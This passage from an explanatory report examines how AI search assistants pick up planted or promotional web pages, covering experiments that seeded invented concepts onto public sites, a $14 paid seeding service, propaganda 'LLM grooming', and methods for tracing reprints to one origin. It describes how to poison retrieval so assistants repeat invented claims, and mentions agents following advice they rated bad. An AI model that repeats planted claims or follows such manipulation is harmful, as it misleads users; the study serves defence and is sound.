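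In the analysis of ordinary questions, pages that identified their author, organisation or date were slightly less likely to be retrieved than other pages and no more likely to be cited. This is only a correlation, but it is no evidence that ChatGPT's search favoured pages with the details a careful reader would look for.

### Invented concepts on ten platforms

Liu and colleagues asked what happens when the invented material appears on large public websites instead of on its own site. They studied ten AI search platforms, four serving mainly the English-language web and six serving mainly the Chinese-language web.

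Researchers asked each platform 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. On average, about eight of a platform's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 sites, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them. A citation to a well-known site may therefore lead to a page that anyone, including the seller, could have written.

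In April 2026 the team published articles about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented engineering method that supposedly cut cavitation in fuel tanks by 94.7%. Within seven days, all of the 10 platforms except Qwen and DeepSeek had cited the articles. After each platform's first citation, 129 of the 205 later answers across the eight platforms (63%) also cited the articles, and 66 (32%) contained one of the distinctive phrases or figures the team had planted.

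An assistant can cite a page without repeating what it says. Perplexity cited the articles in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated the planted details. Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, repeated them in 23 of 35. Whether an assistant repeats the details matters more to the shop owner than whether it cites the page, and a count of citations alone would not measure that.

The team also tried the question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, which many people had already written about. Only three platforms cited the team's articles on it, and they did so in fewer than one in five later answers. Articles about an invented keyboard also reached only three platforms, although nobody else had written about it. The three subjects differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of existing coverage. But the weak result for the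 programming question is what one would expect if independent material crowds out planted material.

The figure of 8 out of 10 comes from a single concept, and the team then tested ten more, including a television show, a soymilk stall and an abstract mechanism. The number of platforms that cited them was:

| Platforms citing the topic | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
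| Number of topics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A typical invented topic therefore reached about half the platforms, and the Cactus Gravity Protocol was at the top of the range. Only the aroma storage box reached none. The researchers concluded that the AI systems had probably misread its name or rewritten it as something else, so they never selected the right pages. This failure at the rewriting step happened to protect users here, but with a real new term it would lead to a confident answer about the wrong thing.

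The team deleted its first set of articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles when tracking ended four days later. A seller who withdraws a false claim can't assume that assistants will stop repeating it the same day.

### The trade in AI answers

Companies now sell this kind of visibility. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers of GEO or closely related services between January 2025 and March 2026, including Profound, which prefers the name "answer engine optimization". English-language providers that gave a price charged $29 to $2,500 a month. Most offered to monitor AI answers and to write or rewrite content, and a few also offered to distribute it across other websites. Much of this is ordinary marketing, and a company does nothing wrong by making accurate information about its products easy to find.

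To test a low-priced service, the team paid one provider $14 to promote an invented research method called PedoSAT. The provider published 13 posts on five public websites within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of its invented terms, which had not appeared in any AI answer or web search before the purchase. The accounts that published the posts had previously posted about unrelated commercial subjects. The test covered one purchase, one invented topic and one platform, so it shows that the service can work, but not how often.

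#### The smart band that didn't exist

The best-known commercial case comes from China. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) recounts an exposé from 15 March 2026, the country's consumer rights day. A company entered a non-existent smart health band into a GEO system, which wrote several promotional articles and published them online. Some AI platforms then listed the band when people asked for recommendations. In another case, a little-known liquor brand used small websites to claim that it outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits, and several AI platforms then placed it among the country's top ten.

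The business continued after the exposure. Beijing Youth Daily found that sellers who used to offer to influence a model's answers now more often promise to improve a brand's "cognitive accuracy" in mainstream models, or to provide "source management". An assistant that defined these new marketing terms from the sellers' pages would make the service sound like quality control.

An industry figure interviewed for the paper said that providers show they have done the job by asking the AI platforms about the client's field before and after the campaign. If the brand appears only the second time, they count that as basic delivery. The shop owner might receive the same kind of proof from her seller. It would show that an assistant had mentioned her shop in reply to particular questions on a particular day, but not that the mention had brought her any customers.

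#### Reddit and the peptide sellers

Some sellers promote their products through existing online communities. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators accused companies selling these products of covertly flooding the forum so that chatbots would pick up the posts. The accusation is plausible, since Reddit was the site that both Google's AI search and Grok cited most in Liu and colleagues' survey. But it rests on the moderators' judgement of who was posting and why, and it doesn't show how much chatbots' answers changed.

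The moderators' statement used the abbreviation AEO. Koebler's article is independent and critical of the practice, but it links the abbreviation to an explanation by Profound, a vendor.

#### The hot dog champion and the pizza update

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain was one of two people who tested the tactic on themselves. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip that changing what AI tools say could be as easy as publishing a blog post. He wrote a post on his little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, citing a fictional contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he reports that OpenAI's and Google's products began telling people that he was the best. According to Ray, who quotes Germain's article, Google's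 products repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

Ray had published a fake story of her own in January 2026, about a Google search update that the company supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI Overviews repeated it within a day and connected the pizza to a real episode in 2024, when Google had struggled with questions about pizza. ChatGPT repeated the story but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements. ChatGPT could make that comparison because Google publishes a record of its updates, which usually doesn't exist for a vendor's phrase.

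Google told the BBC that few people would search for such a thing. It said that "data voids" can lead to lower-quality results and that it was working to keep AI Overviews from appearing in these cases. ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation* reports that the company later tightened its policy. Ray objects that the product had already been live for two years.

Google's point about rarity is fair for hot dog rankings but less reassuring for marketing terms. Almost nobody searches for a new phrase until whoever coined it starts using it on customers, and the people who then look it up are those customers. The shop owner would never have searched for basket empathy scoring if the seller hadn't emailed her.

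Each of these stories covers only one or two queries, so they are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is than the experiments by Guerra and Liu. Like those experiments, though, they show that one page can be enough to cause it.

### Copies that look like agreement

A term that appears on only one page may soon spread to others. In autumn 2025, Ray asked Perplexity for news in her field, and its answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google. Google had released no such update. Perplexity cited two blogs of SEO agencies, which Ray judged to be AI-generated, and the story had spread to several other sites. Her theory is that one AI-written article made up the update and automated publishing systems copied it from site to site. She infers this from the pages and didn't trace the copying, and as a consultant she benefits when readers rely on human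 experts. The invented term still appeared in several sources, which quite possibly had a single origin.

Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology calls this "synthetic consensus". He told Beijing Youth Daily that it is harder to spot than a single fake article because the sources seem to agree. Each page may also look like ordinary promotion, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the pages.

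In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search tools cite AI-generated pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions.

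That figure depends on the detector's accuracy, and AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, since a company may use a model to draft a truthful product page. The questions concerned subjects with plenty of good human writing. The share could well be higher for new marketing terms, where much of the material comes from companies that publish in volume, but the audit doesn't test this.

### When a seller's page helps a competitor

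An assistant can cite a company's "best of" list and then recommend a competitor from it. Makosiewicz (2026) reports this in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*, which describes a small experiment at Ahrefs that began in February 2026. He followed how ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot treated self-promotional pages, such as lists in which a company includes its own brand. The pages sometimes worked as intended, but most citations appeared only on some days, and the worst outcomes for the company came from pages that the assistants found but didn't cite.

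Ahrefs sells SEO and AI marketing tools, and Makosiewicz collected the data with one of them, Brand Radar. The company benefits if marketers conclude they need to keep monitoring AI answers, and a finding that citations come and go supports that conclusion. But the main result has some outside support, because Makosiewicz credits Ray with an earlier finding that Google's AI Overviews often cited such lists while recommending a different brand.

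The two parts of the shop owner's question therefore carry different risks. When she asks which AEO provider to choose, the assistant can compare the seller's claims with those of its rivals, and may well prefer a rival. But only the seller defines basket empathy scoring, so the assistant has no other definition to compare. Makosiewicz suggests that self-promotion works best where there is an "awareness gap", and a newly coined phrase is an extreme case of one. The experiments on promotional text address more directly how models weigh conflicting sources.

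### Data voids or deliberate feeding

Researchers disagree about whether unreliable pages end up in AI answers because someone deliberately feeds them to the models or because nothing better exists. The argument has mostly been about Russian propaganda, but it applies to marketing too.

In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) argues that the Pravda network exists mainly to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic that some people call "LLM grooming". The network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and where Sadeghi is an editor, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. Sadeghi also quotes the propagandist John Mark Dougan, who told a meeting in Moscow that spreading Russian narratives could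 "change worldwide AI".

She also points out that blocking the network wouldn't solve the problem. By May, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated Russian disinformation from other propaganda sources. NewsGuard sells AI companies corrections to false claims, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the threat appears.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition of false claims. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. In a further check, they found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only 4 of those answers used the links to support a false claim.

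The strongest evidence for their view is that all 34 of those answers were replies to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's own or ones that matched very specific Pravda stories. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known claims that reputable outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. The researchers argue that if flooding the web had worked, the sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions.

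Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They acknowledge clear limits in their own study, which used 13 questions on a single day and can't rule out that a campaign would target data voids on purpose. Some answers that avoided supporting a false claim were still flawed. About a third of those that cited Pravda sites without endorsing them presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

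A later study by the British think tank Demos found that 16.6% of chatbot answers repeated or legitimised narratives from a sanctioned pro-Russian outlet, according to *El SEO ya tiene sucesor y tu chatbot es el objetivo* (2026), a Spanish blog post from TIC's en la Web that relays a Euronews report. Demos based its questions on the outlet's own articles. The rates of 5%, 16.6% and 33% depend heavily on how obscure the questions are and on what counts as repeating a claim, so they don't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse.

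The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Sadeghi mainly addresses why people publish false material, while Alyukov and colleagues address the conditions under which chatbots pick it up. Guerra and colleagues' experiment supports part of each view. They deliberately planted pages that surfaced in nearly a third of answers, so feeding chatbots false material can work. But they needed only one page per subject because they had chosen subjects on which nothing else existed.

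With a marketing term, both explanations usually apply. The company that coins the term creates the data void, then fills it by launching the product, whether or not it has considered AI models. An honest product page for basket empathy scoring would end up in the answer the shop owner gets the same way a planted one would, and an assistant that looked only for signs of manipulation would miss it.

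## Sorting the sources and working out what they show

When a search returns the seller's page on basket empathy scoring, the assistant has to judge the page's reliability separately for each thing the shop owner wants to know. The seller knows best what it means by its own phrase, but it is a much less reliable guide to whether the service raises sales.

### Meaning, use and merit

She may want to know what the coiner means by the term, whether anyone else uses it, and whether the thing is new or works as claimed. The coiner's page is strong evidence only for what the coiner means.

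| Question | Value of the coiner's own page | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning: what does the coiner mean by the term? | High | Other statements by the coiner, in case the meaning has shifted |
| Use: does anyone else use the term? | Almost none | Writers with no tie to the coiner who use it in their own sentences |
| Merit: is the thing new? | Low | Older work on the same thing under another name |
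| Merit: does it work as claimed? | Low | A test by someone with no stake in the result |

The answers often differ for the same term. "Answer engine optimization" has a fairly clear meaning and is widely used, at least among sellers, but Google and Forrester dispute how new it is. "Basket empathy scoring" has a clear meaning, but it isn't used outside the seller's page and its merit is unknown. "Crisis actors" came into wide use as a name for something that didn't exist.

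An assistant that is confident about what a phrase means, because it has found a clear definition and forty sites that use it, may wrongly write as though the service works. It can also make the opposite mistake and reject a seller's definition because the seller is biased. That bias gives the seller little reason to misdescribe what its own phrase refers to.

### How reference works treat new terms

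Dictionary and encyclopedia editors have long dealt with people who want an entry for a phrase they have just invented. Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, leaves a term out until someone can show that people use it elsewhere. Its primary sources are actual usages, so an editor shows that "fish" is a current word by giving an example of someone using it. To be included, a term normally needs three independent uses spread over at least a year.

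By that standard, a definition on the seller's page is no evidence that people use the term. A trade article that refers to "what the company calls basket empathy scoring" is little better, because the writer is only mentioning the phrase. A shopkeeper who wrote "we tried basket empathy scoring last winter" would be using it.

*Article wizard/version1/Neologism*, a page from Wikipedia's article wizard, warns that articles on new terms often try to track a term's use across the internet without reliable sources that are independent of the subject. Wikipedia doesn't accept such articles, even when their writers can point to many examples of the term in use.

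Wikipedia's notability guideline doesn't count press releases, advertising or the subject's own website as independent sources. It also usually counts several publications from one author or organisation as a single source. Wikipedia's guideline on companies requires the content to be independent too, so an article that contains only what a company announced doesn't count, even if the journalist has no link to the company.

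Wikipedia editors use these rules to decide whether a topic gets an entry, and they can wait, but the shop owner has to answer an offer now. Whether a term passes these tests also doesn't establish whether the service it refers to is useful. An assistant should therefore count sources as Wikipedia does, but still address terms that Wikipedia would leave out.

### A procedure for sorting

Orvane, a firm invented for this example, sells audit software and has coined the term "tessellated compliance". Its website defines this as splitting a company's yearly compliance audit into small, overlapping checks that run throughout the year. Orvane says this halves audit time. A search returns the definition and eleven other pages, ten of which repeat the claim about audit time. The eleventh is a trade article that mentions the term but reports no tests.

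1. Find the earliest use. The assistant searches for the exact phrase and sorts the results by date. It also checks web archives, because a site owner can change the date on a page. An archived copy proves that the phrase existed by a certain day, but not that nobody used it before. Here the earliest use is an Orvane press release.
2. Label each page by author and stake. The label should record who wrote the page, who paid for it and what they gain if readers believe it. Orvane, its resellers and a reviewer who earns commission all gain from belief, while a rival gains from doubt. If the assistant can't tell, it should write "unknown" rather than "independent".
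3. Trace copies to their origin. All ten pages took the claim from the press release, so they have one origin.
4. Search for older names of the same thing. The assistant leaves out the coined phrase and searches for a plain description, such as "small compliance checks throughout the year". This would lead it to continuous auditing, an established practice with its own literature.
5. List what nobody has tested. "Halves audit time" leaves open whose time Orvane counted, what it compared the result with, how many customers it included and whether the audits still caught as many problems. The assistant found no test of any of these.

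Searching for older names for the idea shows how much of it is new and leads to writers with no connection to Orvane. Their results apply to Orvane's product only as far as it works the same way. A study that found savings from continuous auditing would make Orvane's claim more plausible, but it would not show that the company's software delivers the reduction it claims.

#### Recognising a reprint

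Copies are easy to spot when the text is identical. *Churnalism*, an essay by the Wikipedia user Northamerica1000 rather than official policy, gathers editors' advice on telling news from reprinted press releases. Searching for the headline is a good start. A real news article usually appears on its publisher's site and a few affiliated ones, while a press release turns up on many public relations sites. Other warning signs are no named writer and nearly identical wording in several outlets.

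The essay's main case is a 2016 press release in which Thunder Energies announced that its telescope had detected "Invisible Terrestrial Entities". CNN Money and Yahoo Finance both carried the text with little or no change, so a well-known outlet's name did not guarantee independent reporting. A trade publication ran it under the byline "a News Reporter-Staff News Editor", so it would pass an automated check that looked only for a byline.

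The same essay warns against mistaking independent reporting for reprints. Almost every article about a company quotes the company, because good reporters ask for its side. The Wall Street Journal's exposé of the blood-testing company Theranos quoted Theranos repeatedly. So a quotation from Orvane doesn't make an article a reprint. The assistant should check whether the writer learned anything in the article from someone other than Orvane.

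Identical wording is also becoming a less useful clue that articles share a source, since a seller can ask a language model for ten different versions of one press release. When the wording differs, the assistant has to compare the facts. If all ten articles give the same figure and none adds a customer, a method or a date, they probably have one origin. A shared mistake is stronger evidence, because writers who checked independently would rarely make the same one.

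### What the Orvane pages prove

A short calculation shows how much the count of origins matters. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the assistant gives the claim that Orvane's method halves audit time a 20% chance of being true before it reads anything. Suppose also that Orvane would make the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were false. The calculation then runs as follows:

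1. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.1875, or about 1.19.
3. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.1875 = 0.297.
4. The new probability is 0.297 ÷ 1.297, or about 23%.

Orvane's claim moves the estimate by only three percentage points, because a company in its position would probably say the same thing either way.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the claim is true |
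|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| Orvane's claim, counted once | 0.25 × 1.1875 | 23% |
| Ten pages, wrongly counted as independent | 0.25 × 1.1875¹⁰ | 58% |
| Orvane's claim and one favourable independent test | 0.25 × 1.1875 × 5 | 60% |

The independent test in the last row has a likelihood ratio of 5, so a favourable result is five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. An assistant that miscounts the ten pages ends up almost as confident as one that has found a real test. Orvane can pay for twenty copies, which would raise the first assistant's confidence to 89%.

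Once the assistant has counted the original press release, the copies should add nothing. A site that reprints press releases without checking them would have run this one whether or not it was true, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose instead that one editor had done some checking, and would have run the story with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. Her article would have a ratio of 1.5 and would raise the estimate from 23% to 31%. The trade article also has a ratio of about 1 on audit time, because its writer tested nothing, though it is some evidence of use.

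A real test can also lower the estimate, which no number of reprints can do. Suppose the test would favour Orvane with probability 0.75 if the claim were true and 0.15 if it were false, which gives the ratio of 5 in the table. An unfavourable result would then have a ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.29, and cut the estimate from 23% to 8%.

#### The same calculation for meaning

Suppose the assistant again starts at 20%, this time for the proposition that Orvane uses "tessellated compliance" to mean splitting the yearly audit into small, overlapping checks, since it could have guessed this meaning from the words. The probability that Orvane's site would give this definition is 0.95 if Orvane means this and 0.02 if it means something else. The likelihood ratio is 47.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 11.9 and the probability to 92%.

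The starting point and the source are the same as before, but the result differs because Orvane has a good reason to advertise a saving that doesn't exist and almost no reason to publish a false definition of its own phrase.

#### Which numbers are guesses

Every probability in these calculations is a guess, including the 20% starting points and the test's ratio of 5. The estimate on audit time is sensitive to these guesses. If the chance of Orvane making this claim when it was false were only 50%, its word would raise the estimate to 32% instead of 23%. If that chance were 30%, the estimate would be 44%. Starting from 10% instead of 20%, with the other guesses unchanged, would give 12%. The estimate on meaning is less sensitive, though it would fall to 70% if the 0.02 were 0.10.

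An assistant shouldn't present 23% to a user as a measured figure. It could improve the guesses behind that number by counting how many similar vendor claims proved true when tested. The finding that ten unchecked copies add nothing holds whatever the guesses are, as long as the assistant has traced the copies correctly.

### When an interested party is worth believing

Economists have studied what a listener can learn from someone who gains by being believed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that the listener can't check.

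In their best-known example, a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to act on the true quality, while the seller wants the buyer to act as if it were higher by *b*. Both know this. Crawford and Sobel proved that if *b* is above zero, the seller can't credibly communicate the exact quality. At best, the buyer learns which of several ranges it falls in, and *N* ranges are possible only if 2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* is less than 1.

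- If *b* is 0.01, the seller can communicate up to seven ranges.
- If *b* is 0.1, only two are possible: below 0.3 and above 0.3. The buyer acts on the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A seller whose quality is exactly 0.3 would like the buyer to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching from one message to the other.
- If *b* is 0.25 or more, the seller's words carry no information.

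This explains why the same page can be good evidence of what a term means but poor evidence of how well the product works. When Orvane defines its term, its interests nearly match its readers', because a customer who misunderstands the product is likely to complain or leave. But Orvane wants readers to believe the product saves a lot of audit time, whether or not it does. If false claims carried no risk, a vendor with a useless product would copy the claims of a vendor with a good one. The guessed ratio of 1.19 is a little above 1 because advertising law and angry customers make false claims somewhat risky.

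#### Claims that a reader can check

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers a seller who can leave things out but can't lie, for example because the buyer can check any statement. The buyer can then do surprisingly well by assuming the worst consistent with what the seller has shown.

Suppose products like Orvane's save 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of audit time, and each vendor can prove its own figure. A vendor whose product saves 50% will publish the proof. Buyers can then infer that any vendor that doesn't publish proof saves them at most 40%, so a vendor at 40% will publish too. The same reasoning applies to each lower figure, until only the vendor whose product saves nothing has a reason to stay silent. A sceptical buyer would likewise read "saves up to 50%" to mean that one customer saved half and the others perhaps saved nothing.

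This works only if the buyer knows which facts matter and what the seller knows, and buyers rarely know either about a new term. Orvane may never have measured its customers' audit times, in which case its failure to publish them shows only that it has no evidence. But an assistant can still suggest asking for facts that somebody can check, in place of unverifiable claims: the audit hours before and after, the number of customers, and the name of one who will confirm the figures.

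Under the guesses in the Orvane example, a vendor's silence can also be more informative than its claims. Orvane would advertise a real saving 95% of the time, so if it had said nothing about audit time, the estimate would have dropped from 20% to 6%.

Milgrom and Roberts also asked whether competition between interested parties can protect a less sophisticated buyer. They found that it can if the parties' interests are opposed enough that somebody always gains by revealing a missing fact. Google and Forrester provide some competition of this kind for "answer engine optimization", but nobody does for "tessellated compliance". Orvane's ten resellers can't take the place of an opponent because they all profit from its sales, and Orvane's rivals may prefer to adopt a phrase that sells instead of attacking it.

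### Why missing criticism proves little

An assistant that searched for criticism of tessellated compliance would find none, and might count that in Orvane's favour. How much it should count depends on how likely a critic was to have published something if the claim were false.

Suppose a claim about a phrase this new would have drawn published criticism with probability 0.05 if it were false and 0.01 if it were true. The absence of criticism then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04, and raises the estimated probability that the claim is true from 23% to 24%. For a well-known product, the probabilities of criticism might be 0.80 and 0.10, so the ratio would be 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5, and the estimate would rise to 57%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a lack of criticism can be much stronger evidence for a claim about a well-known product than for one about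 a new phrase.

New terms attract little criticism, partly because few people have heard of them. Testing Orvane's claim properly would also require access to the software and to real audits. Experts who doubt the idea may have published their doubts under "continuous auditing", where a search for Orvane's phrase won't find them. Some critics may also fear a lawsuit. The Wikipedia essay on reprints suggests this fear may explain why it found hardly any critical coverage of the Thunder Energies telescope in reliable sources, even though the claim was wildly implausible.

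An assistant should check whether any independent writer has examined the product before it treats a lack of criticism as evidence. If none has, the lack of criticism only reflects the lack of independent coverage.

### How well models can sort sources

Two studies from 2026 tested parts of this work, though neither looked at new terms in particular. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) asked five small open models to judge the authority of websites and compared their judgements with PageRank, Google's measure of how many links a page gets from other important pages. The best result came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which saw only the sites' domain names. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

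Text from the sites often made the rankings worse. Adding an extract from each site lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63 when Qwen3-32B scored ten sites together. Yao and colleagues suggest that long passages draw a model's attention to style. But text helped the model pick the more authoritative of two sites with close PageRanks. It was right 37% of the time from the names alone, which is worse than guessing, and 73% of the time with the text.

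They also tested whether these judgements improve answers, using 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs. Each question came with ten documents, deliberately drawn from both high- and low-ranked sites. When the models used all ten, they answered 51% to 58% of the questions correctly, barely better than chance. When the models first scored the sources by web address and kept only the top one, three or five, they got 63% to 77% right. Keeping the most relevant documents instead made four of the five models less accurate.

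That last result is worrying for new terms, because the coiner's page is nearly always the most relevant one. The authority filter wouldn't solve the problem, because it measures prestige rather than independence. A large SEO company can have many links and also a direct stake in what it publishes. If Yahoo Finance reprinted Orvane's press release, the filter would probably rank the reprint above the blog of an accountant who had timed her own audits.

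#### Labelling authors and purposes

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested a method closer to labelling by author and stake. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and examined 761,495 of the resulting citations. GPT-4o mini, an older, small model, labelled each cited page by type of publisher and purpose. On samples of 200 pages, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time on type of publisher and 88.5% of the time on purpose. A cheap model can therefore do most of this sorting.

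Some of the errors matter a lot for marketing, though. Two of the study's own examples are blog posts from a probiotics seller and a fitness-app company. The model labelled both as written by individuals, although its instructions were to class corporate blogs as company pages. It also classed the fitness company's post as informing rather than promoting. Company pages received 21.1% of citations, but pages that the model classed as promotional received only 2.5%. Many of the other company pages were probably honest documentation, but a vendor's "What is AEO?" article could easily be classed as informing too.

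Seo and colleagues then used a table to score each type of publisher from 1 to 5 in ten subject areas. They had ten specialists per subject check the scores. These are the scores for three of the areas:

| Publisher | Law, including compliance | Software and data | Shopping and travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official institution | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Research paper | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| News | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Wiki or forum | 1 | 5 | 4 |
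| Individual's blog | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Company | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A score of 1 or 2 counts as unsuitable, and 27.1% of all citations scored that low. The share was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, where bad advice can do the most harm. Across all subjects, it ranged from 8.0% for GPT-5 to 33.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, mainly because GPT-5 cited more official sources and fewer blogs. Company pages made up roughly a fifth of every model's citations. Extra reasoning didn't help in the two pairs of models that allowed a comparison, from Perplexity and xAI. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the rates may have changed.

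The table works well for questions that neutral sources have already answered, but it gives poor results for coined terms. Orvane's own definition would count as a company page about compliance, score 2 and be rated unsuitable, even though no better source for that definition exists.

A second table, which matches a page's purpose to the type of question, has the same problem, but worse. It classes a request for a definition as a factual question, for which a promotional page gets the lowest score, 1. It classes whether something is worth buying as a comparison, for which the same page gets an acceptable 3. For a new term, those scores are the wrong way round. The low score is there because a seller may choose its facts selectively even when they are accurate. That is a sensible worry about most factual questions, but not about what a company means by its own phrase.

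Another gap in the labelling instructions is that they class press releases as reporting, alongside news articles, and reporting scores 4 on factual questions. If the shop owner asked how much audit time Orvane's method saves, ten copies of Orvane's press release could each score 4, while the product page they promote scored 1. An assistant would do better to score each claim by where it originated than to score each page by its format.

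Good sources are also of little use if the model misreports them. GPT-5 chose the most suitable sources of the ten models, but 42.3% of its citations didn't support the statements they were attached to. The figure was 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which cited far more blogs.

Neither study tested whether a model could trace ten reprints to one press release, or notice that a reviewer earns commission from a product they review. The Orvane estimate depends heavily on tracing reprints, since an error there is enough to raise it from 23% to 58%.

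## How language models weigh promotional text in practice

An assistant that weighed Orvane's pages properly would trust a claim less when its author stood to gain from it, and would count ten copies of a press release as one source. Researchers have tested whether models do both, but none of the experiments below involved a newly coined term. In most of them, the model also saw a second source that contradicted the first, which an assistant looking up basket empathy scoring wouldn't have.

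### Discounting a seller's advice

Models can discount self-interested advice quite well when the scenario states who gains. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave ten models short scenarios about finance, property and medicine in which someone recommended an option, and had the models rate that option. The scenarios varied the speaker, using four who differed in how close they were to the listener, and used four different rewards for making the recommendation.

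The researchers compared these ratings with a formula from psychology for how a rational listener treats advice. It assumes that a speaker tends to recommend the option with the highest value of:

> *w* × listener's gain + (1 − *w*) × speaker's gain

Here *w* is 0 for a purely selfish speaker and 1 for a purely unselfish one. Suppose option A is worth $50 to the listener and nothing to the speaker, while option B is worth nothing to the listener and pays the speaker $100. When *w* is 0.8, the speaker values A at 40 and B at 20, and recommends A. When it is 0.2, the speaker values A at 10 and B at 80, and recommends B. A listener who knows that *w* is 0.2 should therefore learn very little about B from the recommendation.

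In separate conversations, each model also rated how trustworthy the speakers were and how attractive the rewards were. Wu and colleagues put those ratings into the formula and compared its predictions with the model's rating of the option. For the four large conventional models, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. These models' ratings also correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those of people who had read the same scenarios.

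Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 in an assistant's usual position, helping a user who had received it.

The researchers then tried real advertising. They took the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand and product names, and asked three of the models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The last two columns of this table average the results of four ways of putting the questions:

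| Model | Scenarios | Real sponsorships | Real sponsorships, with a prompt about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On real sponsorships, the models' ratings of a product barely correlated with their own ratings of the channel's trustworthiness and incentives. Prompting the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product, particularly its intentions and incentives, raised the correlation significantly in 8 of 12 comparisons, but never above 0.31.

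Part of the drop may have occurred because the material changed. The scenarios ranged from well-disposed speakers with no reward to doubtful ones with a large reward, whereas every YouTube channel had a sponsor. When incentives vary less, they can explain less of the variation in ratings, even if a model is just as careful. The transcripts also contained product details that a model could reasonably consider. A low correlation shows that the models' ratings were inconsistent, not that they were too high.

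Length seems to matter too. With the prompt about motives, the correlation was higher for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest quarter in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, it was practically zero for both. So a vendor's long article would probably be harder for a model to discount than a one-line pitch.

This experiment is the closest to the shop owner's case, because the model had one speaker with a stake in the product, no opposing source and a product name it couldn't recognise. But a sponsored segment is easy to recognise as an advertisement. A vendor's article called "What is AEO?" looks more like a lesson, so it gives a model fewer cues to consider the vendor's motives.

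### Following advice that a model rates as bad

Newer models can recognise bad advice and still follow it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models as agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the shopping task, the agent had to find the best deal among real online listings while avoiding a real scam. The other tasks were to find a safe download among real websites and to pick the code change that fixed a security flaw.

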